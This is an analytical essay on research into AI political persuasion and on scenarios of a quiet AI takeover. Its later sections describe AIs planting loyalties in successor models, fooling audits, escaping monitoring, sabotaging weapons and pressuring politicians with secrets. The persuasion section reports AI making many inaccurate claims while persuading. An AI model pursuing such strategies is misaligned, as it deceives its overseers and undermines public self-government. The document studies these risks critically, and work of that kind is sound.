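*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

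The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professionals. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

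| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement over the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI raised agreement by about 13 points on average, more than the estimated effect of any individual human. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the human's group.

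During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

### Why speed and length mattered

AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

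The limits also reduced the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation, from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims generally persuaded more. But slower, shorter messages differ from long ones in other ways, so the experiment cannot prove that the number of claims was the cause. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, reports that telling an AI to be concise halved the length of its conversations without detectably weakening its effect. That instruction removed only about a third of the claims, which may be why no weakening was detected.

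An AI trying to persuade a minister who wanted two-line answers would therefore lose much of its lead over the best humans. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and it could talk with thousands of people at once.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Many of the claims AI makes when persuading people are inaccurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 claims. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But with that instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

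Lying did not seem to help in itself. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

Participants in the comparison with human experts were poor at noticing errors. The number of false claims a partner made had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied. An official's staff could do better because they can take their time checking a written text, and each false claim they found would give them a reason to distrust the AI.

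In the 2025 experiments, giving the AI information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, so an AI might gain little from tailoring its arguments. The evidence on conversation is less consistent. Talking with AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, but *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which dialogue worked no better than a single basic argument.

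### Voters, signatures and donations

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved potential Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters, about one in ten of whom changed the vote they said they would cast. Researchers measured these intentions right after the conversation, so the figures are not changes in actual votes.

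Other experiments measured what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions by entering their names and email addresses on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Telling the AI to use facts was among the best instructions for changing opinions, but the worst of the eight instructions for getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but won signatures mainly from people who already did. So it may be easier for an AI to mobilize sympathizers than to turn opponents into activists.

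In the fourth experiment in the comparison with human experts, eighteen canvassers competed with AI to raise donations for Save the Children. Their firm had run campaigns for the charity for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, giving away a few pence they had just received was a small sacrifice for participants.

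### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 rated the policy proposals a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

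An AI that could talk with the same people again might renew the effect, but these follow-ups measured only what remained without further persuasion.

### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. That knowledge alone does little to protect users from persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between messages labeled as written by an AI, messages labeled as written by a human expert, and unlabeled messages.

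Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. A persuasive chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. The label gave them almost no new information, because at least 98 percent of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it. The effect fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

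Such a disclosure would be hard to provide for a misaligned AI, because its goals would not be in its instructions and its developer might not know them. A general warning is more practical. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants that AI models can be prompted to manipulate people and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the AI's effect on participants' opinions by about 48 percent. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

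Warnings may work less well for factual beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect on their conspiracy beliefs. A warning may also become less effective if people see it every day.

### From one conversation to a whole country

Suppose a tenth of the public has one persuasive conversation with an AI, and agreement with a policy rises by 12.9 points among them. If nobody else changes their mind, average agreement in the whole population rises by

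0.1 × 12.9 ≈ 1.3 points.

If the effect then fades as it did in the experiments, less than 0.2 points remain several months later. Either figure could matter in a vote as close as Moldova's 2024 referendum, but both measure shifts in opinion rather than votes. A person who moves from 20 to 33 on the scale still opposes the policy, while one who moves from 45 to 58 has changed sides, so the share of people who switch depends on how many started near the middle. Voters also choose between parties that stand for many policies, and some people who change their minds do not vote.

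It would be hard to get a tenth of the public to have such a conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

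The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. When answers to a question about support for payments of $1,500 a month were sorted into yes and no, the secret campaign gained about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation gained 21.

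In the secret group, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Users who did encounter its arguments also changed their views much less than those in the open conversation. A typical secret attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, users in the secret group found the chatbot more biased on average than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

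A hidden AI would also have to choose between arguing forcefully and staying unnoticed. Persuading people without being noticed would be easier in a government office, where officials bring up policy themselves. By contrast, Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of the general public's conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, which found that only about 0.51 percent of conversations in the United States concerned elections or voting.

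Political campaigns can use AI to start conversations with voters. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number used AI agents that could hold thousands of text conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. But voters can ignore a text message. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

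### When both sides have AI

If two rival campaigns used equally persuasive AI on equally large audiences, their effects might cancel out. The table shows how one campaign would gain an advantage if their circumstances differed. Each campaign reaches a tenth of the public unless the table gives another figure, and one conversation moves agreement by 12.9 points towards the side the AI supports.

| Situation | Net change in average agreement |
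|---|---|
| Both campaigns are equal | 0 |
| The first reaches 30 percent of the public, the second 10 percent | 2.6 points for the first |
| The first speaks just before the vote, the second months earlier | 1.1 points for the first |
| Both use the same AI, but it argues for the second only at human speed and length | 0.4 points for the first |
| The second does not know there is anything to answer | 1.3 points for the first |

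The third row uses the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the fourth uses the 4.2 points that AI lost when the researchers restricted it. All the figures are calculated as if opposing effects add up, which these experiments did not test. The arguments may also be unequal in strength, because some positions are easier to defend.

The fourth row is the most relevant to a misaligned AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying AI to both sides could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A misaligned model could do something similar without the company's knowledge, and each campaign would still see its own AI winning people over. Campaigns could protect themselves by using models from different developers or by testing how well one model argues for each side.

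There is still little research on competing persuaders. *Polarization by Design* (2025), a theoretical paper, models leaders who can shape public opinion more cheaply with AI. In the model, a single ruling group pushes the public towards greater division, but competition between two groups can reverse this under some conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AIs argued opposite sides than after a single AI advised them. Those claims had correct answers, unlike many political choices.

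### What the experiments leave open

Nearly all of the large effects come from studies that paid people to discuss one subject with a stranger by text. People who would never agree to such a conversation may react differently, and so may people who have trusted the same chatbot for years. Speech could favour either AI or human persuaders, since listening to 294 words takes longer than skimming them, but a human speaker can build rapport. Few participants had much to lose by changing their minds, and no opposing campaign was trying to win them back.

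None of the experiments tested ministers, judges or senior civil servants on decisions within their own powers. Such officials know their subjects better than most participants did, and AI's lead over the human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Officials also have careers to protect, and advisers who may spot a weak argument. But an official may consult the same chatbot every day for months, which no experiment has reproduced. Some scenarios of an AI takeover assume much stronger persuasion than any researcher has measured.

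### Opinions and orders

Even very effective persuasion differs from the power to give orders. When Hungary lowered its judges' retirement age, the older judges had to leave whether or not they agreed. In the more successful petition experiment, AI gained about one extra signature for every five conversations, and the people it failed to persuade could close the page.

An order also stays in force until somebody repeals it, while most of AI's effect on opinions disappeared within ten months. An order that everyone knows about leaves people who refuse it more isolated, as in Georgia, while a private conversation with an AI does not.

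Orders have limits too, because they work only while people are willing to carry them out. Even the television channels that Vladimiro Montesinos had bought in Peru eventually ignored his instructions.

An AI's chance of getting an order issued depends on how many officials must agree. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading any given official, independently of the others. If approval from any one of five officials is enough, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If three particular officials must all approve the order, the chance is 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent. The 20 percent is close to the effect on petition signing, but it is probably much too high for a decision that could get an official fired.

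## Scenarios of a quiet AI takeover, step by step

No experiment has tested whether an AI could win over enough officials to govern a country, so people who worry about this write scenarios. A scenario cannot show that a takeover is likely, but its writers have to decide who does what and in which order. One of the most detailed scenarios has a human villain, the head of an AI company. Removing him from each step in turn helps to identify which parts of a quiet takeover need a human leader.

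### A chief executive behind the throne

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the AI Futures Project, describes how the head of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, gains control of the United States without a coup. Members of the project, which forecasts AI development, estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator, provided that AI does not take over by itself.

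The story assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, that one company is far ahead of the rest, and that this company's chief executive wants power. The writers acknowledge a tension between the first two assumptions, since developers who cannot check an AI's goals can hardly be sure they set them. The last assumption reflects an old worry in the industry. In an email later disclosed in court, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

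| Date | What happens | What the chief executive contributes |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2027 | Copies of an AI called Agent-3 secretly train its successor, Agent-4, to serve him. | His own access rights, and a story about spies that persuades employees to grant the rest |
| Late 2027 | The US president puts a committee in charge of OpenBrain. Agent-4 talks ambitious members out of grabbing more control and passes its loyalty on to Agent-5. | A seat on the committee, though he loses his special access |
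| Early 2028 | The president in effect closes rival AI projects and gives OpenBrain their computers. Rivals audit Agent-5, which fools their tests. | A motive, because he wants his rivals gone |
| Late 2028 | Agent-5 spreads through the economy and government. It writes his speeches and tilts social media in his favour. | A famous name to promote |
| After the 2028 election | A new president with close ties to him makes him a special adviser. He replaces other advisers with loyal people. | A person whom the president can appoint |
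| Later | The president keeps the legal authority, but the chief executive decides. China negotiates with him first. | A ruler whom others can recognize |

By the end he could probably stage a military coup with weapons that Agent-5 has sabotaged, but he doesn't need to. The AI Futures Project compares him to a shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan while an emperor reigned. The comparison is slightly misleading, because shoguns held a title that the emperor granted.

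Sceptics doubt that flattering news stories and slightly worse advice for rivals could make anyone the country's real ruler. Suppose these methods multiply a person's odds of becoming ruler by ten. Someone who starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance would still have only about a 1 percent chance, while someone who starts at 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) would reach about 34 percent (odds of 10 to 19). The scenario is therefore more believable for a rich and famous executive than for an unknown one. Its defenders add that the AI could coordinate its influence over millions of people while knowing what each of them wants, which no human campaign manager has ever done.

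### The same plan without him

A misaligned AI could skip the first step because it already has goals that nobody intended. Nobody would have to switch off monitoring, prepare false training data or lie to employees, which are the acts in the plan most likely to leave evidence of a crime. But the AI would also have no protector. In the scenario, the person best placed to investigate OpenBrain's models is the one who corrupted them, whereas an honest chief executive could read the records or withdraw the model, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

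Agent-4 can pass its goals on to the next model without human help, as it does in the original story. An AI's goals would probably be better preserved if it trained its own successor than if a company kept replacing its models.

The oversight committee would listen to Agent-4 whether or not the chief executive had a seat on it. This step depends on how persuasive the AI is. In the scenario, Agent-4 is "superhumanly perceptive and persuasive", but the persuasive effects researchers have measured so far are moderate and mostly fade within months.

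In either version, the president signs the order against rival projects, so it has the same legal force. An honest executive might lobby for it, since OpenBrain would gain the computers. Competitors would still demand an audit, and officials could dismiss their suspicions as envy.

The chief executive is harder to replace as the person who gets the credit. If the AI took the credit itself, admirers might defend it as GPT-4o's users did, but everyone else would know to watch it. If it gave the credit to a politician, the politician would gain followers who had never heard of the AI and had no reason to obey it.

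The adviser's post matters less, because Agent-5 could advise the president without an appointment, as chatbots already advise prime ministers. But it could not dismiss the other advisers. That power comes with the president's office, as Viktor Orbán's powers came with his, so Agent-5 would have to talk the president into each dismissal while that adviser's friends argued against it.

At the end of the story, Chinese diplomats go to the chief executive because they know he makes the decisions. A hidden AI would have to reveal itself to hold such talks in its own name. It could reach the same agreement through a president who followed its advice, but it would have to keep the president convinced throughout the talks and for as long as the agreement lasted.

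An AI has one advantage over the chief executive because copies of it can go on pursuing the same goals, while he will eventually die and his successor may not command the same loyalty. The AI's human supporters don't last as long, though. When a politician who supports it retires, his followers choose another, and the AI has to win that one over as well.

### A chief executive who only thinks he rules

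The AI could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the chief executive in place and letting him believe it serves him. He would grant the access, take the credit and accept the post. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI serving him and an AI exploiting him would look basically identical from the outside. Investigators who uncovered the plot might therefore arrest him and leave the AI running.

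By then the leader also could not easily ask other people to help him control the AI, because most of them would oppose his plot against the rest of society if they knew of it. The AI might keep him on even after it no longer needed him, for example because foreign governments preferred to deal with a person. Whether a human or an AI had taken over would then be partly a matter of definition.

It is unclear whether an ambitious executive would see the danger and hold back. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, suggests in episode 46 that an executive who succeeds in making an AI secretly loyal to them should worry, because an AI that can hide this loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding other goals from them. His guest, Tom Davidson, is not convinced. He expects that a company could keep its best tests to itself and train the AI to pass only the weaker tests that outsiders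 use. He also thinks planted loyalties will become possible before AIs can conceal goals on their own, because a million AIs could work out the deception in advance, while a single misaligned AI would have to improvise.

Filan's example is an executive who is 95 percent sure that the AI is loyal. If the plan would otherwise work, the executive gains *G* with probability 0.95 and loses *L* with probability 0.05, so the attempt looks worthwhile whenever

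0.95 × *G* > 0.05 × *L*, or *L* < 19 × *G*.

The risk therefore deters only someone who thinks that losing everything to an AI would be at least nineteen times as bad as ruling would be good. Many people would agree, but the scenario is not about them. Davidson concedes that a company worried about misalignment would be slower to put its AI into the armed forces, which would make a coup harder.

### Which coup plans work without a human leader

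Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, think that most of the ways a small group could use AI to seize power would work almost unchanged for an AI seizing power for itself. Both kinds of takeover require an AI that is better than top experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. An AI that is secretly loyal to a small group would also act much like one with a secret goal of its own. Either AI would pass its safety tests, wait, and build the same loyalty or goal into the systems it helps design.

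Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. Automation could remove this obstacle for both a misaligned AI and an elected leader by replacing those people with machines. An attacker also wouldn't have to control the whole army. Forethought cites a coup that 60 soldiers carried out in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and one in Ghana in 1981 that took only ten. Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the attacker and the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis.

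The authors also note exceptions. People are less likely to use an AI for a coup if it is obviously misaligned, so such an AI loses the chance to gain power through a plotter. A president, as commander-in-chief, can openly demand obedient military AI, but a company has to keep any loyalty it plants in a model hidden permanently. Davidson imagines somebody testing a stored copy of a model five years later and finding the planted loyalty. An AI acting for itself would have the same problem as the company, and it would not control where the copies were stored.

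The routes in the report differ in how much they depend on a human leader:

| Route | What a human leader adds | If the AI acts for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one person | A commander's right to give orders | It has to influence the commander. |
| Secret loyalty in military AI | The instruction to plant it | It could plant its own goals in systems it designs. |
| Hacking military AI | Control over who may use the best hacking AI | It has the skill already, but must escape monitoring. |
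| Secretly building new weapons | Factories, money and legal ownership | It needs people or companies to own the factories. |
| Removing checks by legal steps | An elected office | It needs officeholders at every step. |

Hacking and secret loyalties carry over best, but neither is persuasion. The legal route, which is closest to what Orbán did in Hungary, carries over worst. The paper's claim is therefore more convincing for AI takeover in general than for an AI that relies on persuasion and copies an elected leader who dismantles democracy.

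Even a takeover by force may be harder than it looks. Davidson told AXRP that a real military would use hundreds of specialized AI systems that interact in complicated ways, not one model in thousands of identical robots. A company's main AI would have to keep secret control of all these systems while contractors and the armed forces checked the designs.

### When every visible actor is human

In the extreme case, a persuasive AI takes over while people still do all the visible work. Human soldiers fight, human managers run the factories and human scientists develop the weapons. An observer would see one group of people defeating the others, but it would still be an AI takeover because the winners' goals would come from the AI.

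An AI without capable robots would have to work this way, since it could not run an economy alone. It would have to keep people fed and working, and its most useful demand would probably be for more robots. Building them would give its opponents time to act, and they could watch for that demand as a warning sign.

They could also fight back without knowing about the AI, as they would against any movement that threatened their rights. Hiding the AI protects it from being switched off, but the people who act for it could still face this opposition.

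In another version, no AI has a plan. Members of a political or religious group might use persuasive AI on themselves to strengthen the beliefs they already hold. If the tool worked, the group would grow more dogmatic and recruit more people, who would use the tool in turn. Any mistake in the original beliefs would spread as the group grew. The members would have chosen each step themselves, and an investigator who examined the AI for hidden goals would find none.

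### Backing many politicians at once

An AI that needs human leaders could help dozens of ambitious people in several countries, then concentrate on those who advance and drop those who fail. People who take this idea seriously argue that the AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than humans. They reason that Lenin and Hitler took over states using only human abilities, so an AI should be able to help someone else do the same.

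The main objection to these scenarios is that people everywhere already compete for power, so somebody would probably have used any easy way to win it. Societies also adapt. People who notice something strange in their politics begin to push back before they fully understand it, whereas a flaw in a computer program stays open until someone repairs it. Persuasion may be especially hard for an AI to dominate, because humans have practised it on each other for as long as they have lived in groups.

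Proponents of the idea reply that such defences have failed before, usually in a crisis. Lenin had failed for years before the First World War gave him an opening. An AI could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one, and by supporting several people it would depend less on any one person's luck.

The disagreement is largely about whether one failure makes the next attempt harder. Suppose an AI backs twenty politicians, one after another, and each has a 5 percent chance of taking over a state. If the chance never changes, at least one of them succeeds with probability

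1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If society learns from every attempt, so that each failure halves the next politician's chance of success, the probability that any of them succeeds is below 10 percent, no matter how many politicians the AI backs.

Moldova had new laws against Ilan Shor's methods within a year of the 2024 votes, but its police knew they were dealing with Shor. If a politician took a chatbot's advice and lost, the defeat would look like any other, and nobody would learn much from it. Countries would therefore adapt slowly to a hidden AI at first. If its role came out, they could adapt suddenly, and all the politicians it had helped might fall under suspicion together.

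The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include only people who succeeded. Estimating a politician's chances would also require counting the would-be dictators who failed. Lenin and Hitler also sought power for themselves, so their cases show that a determined person can capture a state, but not that a hidden patron could control that person afterwards.

A more modest strategy would avoid the long odds. If eight candidates run for president and the AI advises them all, its help may give none of them an advantage, but the winner will have taken its advice. Lobbyists do something similar when they donate to both parties, and they usually get a hearing in return.

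### The politician who stops listening

A politician who rises with an AI's help may ignore it once in office. Human patrons have faced the same problem. In Ecuador, Lenín Moreno turned against Rafael Correa, and in Georgia, President Giorgi Margvelashvili defied Bidzina Ivanishvili.

A politician who knows about the AI will weigh what obedience costs. Let *H* be the value of the AI's future help and *D* the cost of doing what it asks. Let *S* be the harm that the AI could do by revealing a secret, and *r* the chance that it would carry out the threat. The politician obeys if

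*H* + *r* × *S* > *D*.

Suppose that during a campaign the AI's help is worth 10 to a candidate, and doing what it asks would cause the candidate harm of 4. The candidate obeys without any threat. After the victory, the new president has a civil service, a party and the police, so the AI's help may be worth only 3. If the secret could do damage of 8 but the president sees only a 10 percent chance that the AI will reveal it, obedience is worth 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.8. That is less than 4, so the president refuses. These numbers are invented, but the AI's help will often be worth less to a candidate who has won. An AI that tested its politicians' obedience in minor posts could therefore still misjudge how they would behave in high office.

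**Dependence** would keep *H* high. A president who had replaced speechwriters, analysts and lawyers with one AI could not easily do without it, but could switch to a competitor's AI if a good one existed. Closing rival projects in the OpenBrain story therefore also serves to leave officials without an alternative. Dependence also ends if the developer withdraws the model.

**Shared aims** would lower *D*. A politician who already wants more data centres and fewer rules for AI loses nothing by supporting them. This is probably the most reliable bond, because the politician would act the same way without supervision. But it lasts only as long as the aims match, and an AI with strange goals would sooner or later ask for something that no politician wants. The AI could try to change the politician's mind, but it might have to do so again every few months.

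**Secrets** give less reliable leverage than they seem to. Vladimiro Montesinos's tapes made it dangerous for President Fujimori to dismiss him, but both men lost power after one of the tapes leaked. An AI that revealed it had helped a president would risk retaliation from someone who commands the police and may be able to order its developer to shut it down. The president could also call the evidence fabricated, and many voters would find that plausible if the evidence came from an AI.

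Other ties between an AI and a politician would be very weak. No court would enforce a promise made to an AI, and a politician's gratitude is unreliable. Ivanishvili could end a prime minister's career because his party controlled parliament. An AI would need enough obedient members of parliament to do the same, and any of them could disobey too. It could threaten to help a rival at the next election, but a president in a final term would have little reason to care.

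An unwitting proxy, such as a minister who thinks of the AI as a useful tool, creates a milder problem for the AI. If the minister rejects its advice, the AI loses little and can try again the next day with a better argument, but it can never be sure that any one decision will go its way.

### Losing influence when nobody seizes power

In all the scenarios so far, someone or something tries to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any such attempt.

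In their account, economies and states serve people because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This need gives rulers a reason to keep people reasonably content. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that kept human workers would lose to companies that did not. Governments would face similar pressure from foreign rivals. As institutions came to need people less, they would have less reason to do what people want.

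Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them. They also expect the loss of influence to spread from one area to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying against laws that protect workers and on advertising that changes public opinion of those laws.

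Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. Orbán's opponents could name the man and the statute they objected to, but opponents of this kind of takeover would face thousands of managers and ministers, each with a sensible reason for using a better tool.

Resisting an elected aggrandizer is difficult because too few people join in. In this future, protest might not help much even if everybody did. As a rough illustration, a strike by half of all workers would stop about 30 percent of production if human work accounts for 60 percent of it, but only 2.5 percent if human work accounts for 5 percent. Machines could also have replaced the police officers and soldiers who might have refused to break up a demonstration.

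The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI competes with people across almost the whole range of mental work, so there may be no other work to move to. They accept that people might remain rich, through public payments or shares in companies, and lose only their say in how society develops. Norway is one exception to their oil comparison. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state needs its taxpayers less.

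People might also notice the change and stop it, but that would be harder than voting out one ambitious leader. Many countries and companies would have to give up an advantage at about the same time, and those that refused would profit.

This kind of decline and a takeover by a persuading AI could look alike for years, but the same fix would not work for both. If a misaligned AI were steering officials, replacing it with an honest one should give them back much of their freedom to decide. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect honest AIs to be enough to stop the decline, because the pressure to hand over more work would remain even if every AI did exactly what its developers intended.

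An AI could also gain power by persuasion while officials hand over decisions to AI systems out of convenience. Politicians who disobey the AI are an obstacle because their signatures are still required. The more decisions officials hand over, the fewer people the AI would have to persuade.
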